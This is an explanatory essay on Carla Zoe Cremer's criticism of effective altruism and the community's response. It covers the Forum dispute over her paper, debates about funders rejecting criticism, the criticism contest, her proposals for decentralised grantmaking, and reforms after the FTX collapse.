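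Another commenter blamed the Forum's voting system for discouraging criticism. A comment with a 90% chance of scoring +4 and a 10% chance of scoring −1 has an expected score of 3.5, so it is worth posting if scores are a rough guide to usefulness. But most people dislike a public −1 more than they enjoy a +4, so they don't post it. The commenter noticed that many users had almost no comments with negative scores and took this as a sign that they were avoiding the risk, though they might just write comments that people like. If the commenter is right, a lot of criticism would go unposted even if every funder in EA promised not to penalise critics.

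Cremer wrote after publication that EAs had so far been kind to her, and that she hoped to be an example to others who wanted to voice an opinion.

### Did the post exaggerate?

One reader was suspicious of the whole post because EA was a trusting community that had recently come into a lot of money, which made it a tempting target for dishonest people. The reader thought most of the post consisted of "bravery claims", the blogger Scott Alexander's term for statements about how daring it is to hold one's view. The reader argued that it is easier to start a discussion about being silenced than to defend a paper's main claims, and that EAs tend to side with anyone who says they are being silenced. The reader didn't know Cremer and asked whether a named member of the community could vouch for her.

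Ben (probably Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI) had been her adviser there for a little over a year. He had not reviewed the paper and had no first-hand knowledge of the discussions with reviewers, but he had talked to her about it several times while she was working on it. He was very confident that her frustration was genuine, and thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the post as a strategy to attract funding or win sympathy for the paper's arguments.

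The reader thanked Ben and added a note at the top of the original comment, pointing to his reply. They now thought exaggeration or bad faith less likely, though they didn't withdraw the general argument. That seems about right, because Ben's testimony was about Cremer's sincerity, and a sincere person can still misjudge what other people meant. But the reader had little evidence for the original suspicion apart from the way the post was written, and people who have been under pressure not to publish something will naturally write about the pressure.

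Cremer's supporters could be suspicious too. The anonymous critic found it strange that Rubi was defending the establishment from a new account, and mentioned a senior researcher who had made similar objections to an earlier draft. The researcher denied being Rubi and asked the moderators to check IP addresses. Rubi said that "Rubi" was a real-life nickname and that the two had never met.

### Torres's part in an early draft

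Another dispute was over Torres's claim to have co-authored a late version of the paper. The commenter who reported the claim called it "extremely deceptive" that neither the paper nor the post had mentioned this. The commenter also said the Forum had banned Torres by then, and asked whether Torres's connection to the paper might have contributed to the hostile reception.

Cremer, who posts as CarlaZoeC, replied that there was nothing to hide. She said the reviewers saw a completely different paper from the early draft by Torres and Kemp. She remembered video calls in which the three agreed to remove the sections Torres had supplied and to cite Torres's short book where relevant. About 30 people had commented on the paper over its many versions, and she doubted that it made sense to call version 1 and version 20 the same paper. She had wanted to start a critical discussion inside EA, but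 she thought Torres was by then trying to turn other people against it.

If this account is accurate, it answers the charge about authorship well. Someone whose sections have been cut from a paper is not normally listed as an author, and the final version cites Torres openly. The account is less convincing as a reason for leaving the paper's history out of the Forum post. Readers of the post were asked to judge how EAs had treated the paper, and many would have wanted to know that it began as a draft by one of the movement's fiercest opponents.

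That history would matter most if it explained the reviewers' behaviour, but Cremer had said that they didn't know about it. Another commenter could still see why reviewers might have taken the paper as a hostile attack if they read it after Torres had begun attacking longtermists in public. The commenter also thought that the authors' statement "We are both longtermists" left out a third author who hated longtermism. Both points assume that Torres was still an author of the version that reviewers read, which Cremer denied. Torres reportedly described co-writing a "penultimate version", while Cremer said it was a very early one, and readers could not tell who was right without seeing the drafts.

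Torres's reputation had been one reason for ending the collaboration, because Cremer expected many EAs to discount anything with Torres's name on it. Cremer and Kemp had also considered adding respected EAs as co-authors to make the paper more credible, but decided against it. The two critics had changed their plans because of how they expected EAs to react, which is a mild form of what the post complained about, though a sceptic could call it managing appearances.

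### Can a funder turn down bad criticism?

Rubi accepted that a field is in terrible shape if criticising its dominant view costs people funding. But Rubi thought it was completely valid for *poor* criticism to cost people funding, and that funders even had a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong arguments that would do harm if people believed them. David, who had defended the paper's view of democracy, thought this gave funders a "huge and dictatorial responsibility".

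Rubi then said that funders should not spend money on censoring bad ideas, but need not spend it on promoting them either. Cremer read this as a hint that she and Kemp deserved to lose their funding. Rubi denied it and said their paper was well within acceptable limits. Rubi worried that funders would overcorrect and keep funding people who consistently did weak work, for fear of being called censors.

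A commenter named Guy argued that funding should never depend on agreeing with the funder. Someone replied that a Christian foundation is surely entitled to prefer applicants who believe in the Bible, and an animal rights group those who care about animals. Guy accepted that this was legal and moral but doubted that it was a good way to find the truth. A funder might at first ask only that researchers think animals matter, but as it kept judging their work, it could come to favour those who shared its more specific conclusions, such as a preference for improving farm conditions.

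The same problem arises when a funder tries to judge only quality. People tend to find arguments for their own views more convincing, so an honest grantmaker may mistake good criticism for bad and reject it. Several commenters thought that more funders would help. One pointed out that rejection by many independent funders would be better evidence that a critic's work was weak. But the same commenter didn't think more funders would solve the problem, because funders who agree about everything are little better than a single funder, and funders who disagree too much will pay for work that the others consider harmful.

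The philosopher Michael Plant's experience shows how hard it can be to tell disagreement from neglect. He wanted charities to give more weight to how happy people say they are. He had raised this about once a year since 2015 with GiveWell, an influential charity evaluator, and felt that its staff more or less dismissed him until 2021. A researcher at Open Philanthropy answered that he had looked into the subject in 2015, found major problems with the evidence and moved on. The researcher had since read some of Plant's work and disagreed with it. Plant replied that it would have been really helpful to hear this at the time. For years he had no objection from Open Philanthropy to answer, though nobody had punished him or told him to be quiet.

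Karnofsky later replied to anonymous critics (*All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*) that a funder has to judge potential grantees but should avoid creating perverse incentives. That is difficult when applicants don't know why they were rejected. Another Open Philanthropy employee, lukeprog, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that the organization turned down the vast majority of opportunities, for many different reasons, and that most of the guesses he had come across about those reasons were wrong. A critic who is denied a grant may therefore blame the criticism when it had nothing to do with the decision, and others may come to believe the same.

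None of this justifies the advice that Cremer said she received. Lukas made the point with the extreme example of a researcher who wants to publish an article saying that EA must be stopped. A funder might reasonably hesitate to support that person. But a colleague who thinks the article is wrong should explain why, and if the article is right, publishing it is important. The effect on funding is not a good reason to withhold the article in either case.

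A funder can turn down poor criticism without suppressing dissent, as long as it would also turn down equally poor work that it agreed with. Cremer thought critics faced a higher standard, and wrote in the post that the burden of proof on her and Kemp had been "unbelievably high" compared with papers closer to orthodox views. Someone could test this by comparing how reviewers and grantmakers treat critical and orthodox work of similar quality, but nobody in the thread had such a comparison.

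## Did institutions become more responsive to criticism after 2022?

Funders had promised in December 2021 not to punish critics, but Cremer's Forum post had also called on EA to break up its large funding bodies, protect whistleblowers, pay for critical work, make grants more transparent and give members some control over the money. The first objections were that a movement cannot break up a private foundation and that her proposals were not detailed enough to act on.

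### Cremer's longer list

Cremer then wrote a longer list, *EA Structural Reforms*, with input from Kemp, and circulated it among funders. She divided it into ideas she was fairly sure of and ideas she thought should be researched first. For the first group, she wanted EA to hire someone full time to work out the options and put one into practice.

She was sure that people who exposed wrongdoing at EA organisations should have legal, financial and social support. She wanted every institution to list its funders on its website, and grantmakers to report conflicts of interest in detail. She also wanted each institution to halve its reliance on EA money within five years, so that it had to convince outsiders that its work was good. She proposed that EAs post their worries about the central organisations once a year and vote on them, and that one of those organisations promise in advance to address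 the worry with the most votes.

Her most ambitious proposal was for EAs to make funding decisions collectively within five years. She would begin with small pots of money in a safe cause area and compare several methods of distributing them. Meanwhile, a random sample of EAs would review the decisions of an existing grant committee. Each method would involve subject experts and include a public discussion followed by a vote. She was less sure about setting up an independent foundation to investigate EA, with a minimum budget tied to what EA spent on other things.

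This partly answered the complaint about detail, though she did not define who counted as an EA or say how much weight the experts would get. She wrote that she would explain her reasons only if she got a clear signal that it was worth her time.

In February 2022, Carla Zoe Cremer spent an hour in William MacAskill's office arguing for the reforms. By her account in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, he told her that opinion among the leadership was quite diverse. She then emailed him the steps needed to test decentralised grantmaking. On the EA Forum, she added that she had offered to advise the project but wanted his team to hire somebody else to lead it. MacAskill said he was busy and would forward the email to his team, and she never heard from them again. She also wrote that it would be ridiculous to hold him solely responsible. According to her, he later tweeted that he had been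 wrong to give such measures a low priority.

### The criticism contest

EA's most visible response to the demand for criticism was a contest with cash prizes. *Announcing a contest* (2022) invited entries on anything from factual errors to the philosophy behind EA, with a planned $100,000 in prizes and a deadline of 1 September. The organisers received 341 entries and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them.

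Alex Bates won the largest prize, $25,000, for rebuilding GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and criticising its treatment of uncertainty. The other two top prizes were $20,000 each. Jennifer Lin won one for reviewing an influential forecast of when advanced AI would arrive, and Lukas Gloor won the other for proposing a new approach to population ethics. Seven runners-up received $5,000 each, and 20 others received $1,000 each.

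In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the contest's organisers for paying for public criticism at all, but asked readers to look at the kinds they had announced they would not reward. His essay won $1,000. A later critic counted only four winners that criticised effective altruism itself. One judge agreed that important kinds of critique were missing, and liked a suggestion from Michael Nielsen, a runner-up, for a second panel of people strongly opposed to EA.

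The critic's count of four is strict because it includes only essays that might make someone think less of EA or consider leaving it. It excludes Nuño Sempere's review of $200 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on criminal justice reform, which he judged a worse use of money than its grants in global health. It also excludes an anonymous attack on the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Both won $5,000, the second even though several of the judges were affiliated with CEA, so the contest did reward people for criticising powerful organisations. It was much less suited to a proposal like Cremer's, because the judges couldn't change who controls the grants.

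Another judge, who read 170 entries, found dozens of new points but said most people repeated the same criticisms, some of which dated from 2011. He thought this might mean that EA ignores its critics, or only that critics don't read each other.

### Would the reforms have limited the damage from FTX?

On 11 November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's largest donors and had pledged to give away his fortune. He was later found guilty of fraud.

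In one of the contest's losing entries, a pseudonymous author had warned about him, arguing that EA's reliance on his money created a conflict of interest and complaining that 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, had covered him very favourably. After the results came out, one of the judges recommended the essay, while disagreeing with some of its claims.

Cremer published her essay in Vox at the end of January 2023. In her view, EA had relied on individuals with good intentions when it needed institutions that could catch their mistakes. She did not blame longtermism or utilitarianism. She thought that whistleblowing incentives and democratic grantmaking would probably have reduced EA's exposure to Bankman-Fried, and that more transparency would have let more people see the warning signs.

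Cremer had met Bankman-Fried. In 2018, when she was an undergraduate, a senior EA suggested that she trade cryptocurrency to raise money for the movement. She agreed to be flown to Oxford for a trial at his trading firm, Alameda, but found the atmosphere strange and decided against it.

Cremer also described a draft document that was circulating at CEA when it was leaked to her in 2019. It proposed scoring EA conference attendees on their "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". Candidates earned points for an IQ above 120 and lost them for an IQ of 100. People who worked on global poverty or climate change got low values, and people who worked on AI or at EA organisations got the highest. The person behind the scheme told her that CEA had dropped it and agreed that the community should know about it, but Cremer said nobody ever told the community.

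Milan Griffes (2023) posted the essay on the Forum. A commenter, JWS, thought it raised very legitimate concerns, apart from a few potshots, and hoped its author would keep talking to the community.

Cremer's claim about FTX is plausible for some of the reforms and weak for others. An independent investigation found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA, 80,000 Hours and many other EA projects, had known about the fraud. If nobody there knew, whistleblowers could not have revealed it. They could have passed on doubts about Bankman-Fried's character, and Cremer asked whether EA leaders had seen such warnings in a private chat. People planning their lives around FTX grants would have wanted to know about those doubts. Listing funders on websites would have helped less, because his support for EA was already public.

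Diversifying funding would have helped most directly, since an organisation that gets half its money elsewhere loses less when a donor goes bankrupt. But Cremer met MacAskill only nine months before the collapse, and her target for reducing reliance on EA money was five years away. Even if organisations had started promptly, it would probably have been too late to make much difference.

FTX's own charitable fund used a form of decentralised grantmaking, letting a large number of outside people recommend grants. Cremer thought this was great, although she doubted that the fund had collected proper data on the results. Spreading out the decisions did not make the money safer, because it all came from the same company. She replied that distributed funding might have given more cautious people a say in whether to accept the money. That would require EAs to share control over accepting donations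 as well as spending them.

Cremer conceded that FTX had not proved her right, and her essay pointed out that Enron had completely evaded its own extensive conflict-of-interest reporting. She thought the reforms had been good ideas beforehand, as ordinary protections against misconduct in large organisations, and that they would catch other problems even if they had missed this one. That is a better argument for the reforms than the claim about Bankman-Fried.

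### Shallow and deep criticism

In January 2023 about ten anonymous EAs published "Doing EA Better", a critique of more than 20,000 words, most of which they had written before the FTX collapse. They took many of their proposed reforms from Cremer.

They argued that EA welcomes shallow critiques but resists deep ones. They used "shallow" for critiques that propose small technical adjustments in the movement's own language, and "deep" for those that suggest EA does something fundamental wrong, criticise prominent people, are political, or sound as if an outsider wrote them. They gave "Democratising Risk" as one example of a deep critique. They wrote that leaders had publicly called such work valuable but had not appeared to discuss its content in any detail since.

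This distinction usefully describes Cremer's experience. She got encouragement, prize contests and a long comment thread, but not the changes she had asked for. It is harder to use as a test, because it combines what a critic says with how the critic sounds. EAs who reject a political essay by an outsider may be protecting their orthodoxy, or the essay may be wrong. Two of the contest's $5,000 prizes also went to broad attacks on EA as a way of life, one of them by Nielsen.

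A researcher who had worked at a core EA organisation disputed that EA was hostile to criticism. The authors replied that he was badly placed to judge, since he was well known and his views were fairly orthodox. He answered that Leopold Aschenbrenner had criticised EA views on economic growth while very young, and that EAs had rewarded him richly for it. He also thought it circular to publish anonymously and then cite that anonymity as evidence that critics have to hide.

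Karnofsky replied for Open Philanthropy, but only to the points the authors had asked him about. He agreed that concentrated funding causes some problems, but had not seen an alternative that looked very promising. He did not see how to define EA's members without either giving a lot of discretion to whoever wrote the definition, which would keep power concentrated, or including the wider world, whose priorities are very different. He also defended putting most of the existential risk money into a couple of risks. He answered the charge that EA served the interests of technology billionaires by saying that Open Philanthropy's main donors had been emotionally reluctant to work on existential risk at all. He asked for more suggestions, "the more specific and mechanistic, the better".

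One commenter rewrote Karnofsky's reply as a series of blunt refusals, ending with a request for more unpaid work. Moderators banned the commenter for a month for attributing insulting words to Karnofsky. But the complaint about unpaid work had some merit, because Karnofsky wanted the details before he could be interested, and Cremer would not write them out until an organisation showed interest. She proposed paying someone to work them out, which would have cost a large funder very little.

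### Who should control the money?

*The EA community does not own its donors' money* (2023), a Forum post that appeared within days of "Doing EA Better", was the most direct reply to the demand for collective funding decisions. It argued that a foundation can take a group's advice without owing the group money. If the donors refused to hand their money over, it said, EA organisations could threaten to reject their grants, but this would put tens or perhaps hundreds of people's jobs at risk and drive away new donors. It also argued that Open Philanthropy's leaders knew far more about the important questions than a random sample of EAs would. As a compromise, it suggested giving the community more say over EA Funds, which was a project of the movement and not a private foundation.

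Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who, with his wife Cari Tuna, supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, wrote that he had seriously considered Cremer's proposal. He had a selfish reason to like it, because he did not enjoy the responsibility. He gave up on it because he could not see how to define the voters. With large sums at stake, people might join just to vote, and he did not think a membership fee would stop them. He cited the Sierra Club, an environmental group that he said had nearly suffered a hostile takeover in San Francisco in 2015. He also expected voters to favour popular causes such as climate change over neglected ones.

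"Doing EA Better" treated infiltration as a solvable problem. It suggested combining several signs of commitment, such as working at an EA organisation or giving away part of one's income for some years, and then drawing a small assembly by lot. This is a good answer to the worry about infiltrators, because few people would go to that much trouble for a tiny chance of being one voice among many. But the voters would be the people most invested in EA, and the reformers had complained that EA was already too insular.

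A commenter named Alexander, probably Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, argued that the usual moral arguments for democracy support giving a say to everyone affected, whereas EAs are a self-selected group. Another commenter agreed that being an EA gave them no more right to decide about mosquito nets than the people of Kenya had. Alexander was more persuaded by the argument that involving more people leads to better grants, but thought this might support forecasting tournaments or having more people recommend grants, and not necessarily voting.

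In the replies to *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, someone argued that employees who accept lower pay also contribute financially. An employee who could earn $100,000 elsewhere and accepts $70,000 from an EA charity is in effect donating $30,000 a year. This is a reasonable basis for some influence over the charity, but it applies only to employees and is little help in deciding how a foundation should spend the rest of its money.

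The ownership argument is a good one against forcing donors to give up control, but it doesn't show that a small voluntary trial, which Cremer had proposed as a first step, would go badly. One commenter expected democratic institutions to have even worse flaws than the existing ones but still wanted to try them in parallel, because they might fund important work that the existing ones missed. Moskovitz asked why such a trial needed his blessing, since other donors could pay for it, and said that if the grants looked good, Open Philanthropy might then support it. That is fair, though many EA projects struggled to find other donors.

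### Whistleblowers, conflicts of interest and boards

Effective Ventures made the clearest reforms. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of its American arm in January 2023, described them in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. Before FTX collapsed, the charity housed about a dozen projects but had no chief executives, and its only in-house lawyer had started in July 2022. It then hired executives, lawyers and more experienced finance staff, and began checking the background of anyone likely to donate above a certain amount. It also strengthened its protections for whistleblowers and formalised conflict-of-interest reporting for its board members and chief executives. Every member of both its boards left, for reasons including burnout, recusal from FTX matters, a claim of misconduct and disagreements with EA's leadership. In choosing replacements, it gave more weight to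 operational experience and less to philosophy.

These changes overlap with Cremer's list, but they are poor evidence that criticism had become more effective. According to Robinson, the boards had begun to discuss reforms before FTX failed but mostly did not act until afterwards. Some changes had causes other than FTX, such as the new rules on harassment, which followed allegations of sexual misconduct against a board member.

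Effective Ventures also decided to close and turn its projects into independent organisations, so its new policies will protect future whistleblowers only if those organisations adopt similar ones. Cremer had wanted legal and financial support for people who spoke up, not only a policy on how to report concerns.

Julia Wise of CEA, Ozzie Gooen of a research institute and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy worked on the *2023 project on reforms in EA*, which aimed to help EA organisations more broadly. They interviewed about 20 people and read nearly every Forum post on reform from the previous year. They produced advice for boards, model conflict-of-interest policies for grantmakers and a guide to whistleblowing. In her summary that November, Wise wrote that few ideas looked like clear wins, because some thoughtful people usually found a proposal promising while others thought it could do harm.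 The project took about two months of one person's time, and she regretted first calling it a "taskforce".

The guide and the model policies were useful, but organisations could ignore them. The record on openness about grants was also mixed. According to "Doing EA Better", the Long-Term Future Fund disclosed in August 2019 that some of its money had gone to grantmakers' housemates and friends. It then tightened its rules but appeared to stop publishing such disclosures. Moskovitz thought critics gave Open Philanthropy too little credit for openness, since it published a good deal about its grants and a whole forum of people criticised them in detail.

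EA was least open about FTX itself. After the crash, Effective Ventures followed legal advice and restricted what staff and board members could say in public, though it relaxed the rule over time. Robinson thought many of the hard decisions from this period were right but acknowledged that silence had left some people feeling ignored. Wise wanted a comprehensive investigation into EA's links with FTX but, in late 2023, knew of nobody conducting one. Effective Ventures had commissioned an investigation of limited scope and later said it planned no more. A commenter who had worked on the reform project, apparently Gooen, pointed out that Open Philanthropy would probably have to fund or organise any wider inquiry, which might discourage investigators from publishing Open Philanthropy's mistakes.

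### More funders

Almost everybody in these arguments wanted EA to have more funders. In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, MacAskill (2023) estimated that Open Philanthropy supplied about 70% of EA movement-building funding. He thought a movement-building project that needed $1 million a year or more would probably have to get it from Open Philanthropy. He wanted more large donors, more people recommending grants and a greater variety of public figures. He also said he would leave the board of Effective Ventures' British arm once it had more capacity.

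MacAskill and Cremer both wanted less centralisation, but MacAskill wanted more organisations and donors making decisions independently, while Cremer wanted more people to take part in each decision. Splitting up Effective Ventures does what MacAskill wanted, but it doesn't give ordinary EAs a vote on decisions.

MacAskill also wrote that calls for "EA" to do something rarely succeed, because nobody is in charge, and that things often don't happen because nobody took them on. That may well be why most reform proposals were not carried out. It is a less convincing explanation for Cremer's proposals, since she had taken them to one very influential person and asked him to find someone to run a trial.

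New funders were hard to find. Wise and her colleagues thought a wider range of funders would clearly be good but saw no easy way to attract them. In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped funding some causes, so people working on them needed other funders. In December that year a Forum post called diversification "nearly impossible" in the short to medium term for medium-sized and large EA organisations.

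A year later, the prospects for diversifying EA's funding looked better. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, jenn (2025) wrote that many people in the AI industry knew about EA and intended to donate, and that the AI company Anthropic might soon sell shares to the public. If enough of its staff give independently, EA organisations could become much less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. But Cremer had wanted EA organisations to raise half their money outside EA so that they would have to persuade people who did not already agree with them. Donations from EAs at an AI company would not require this.
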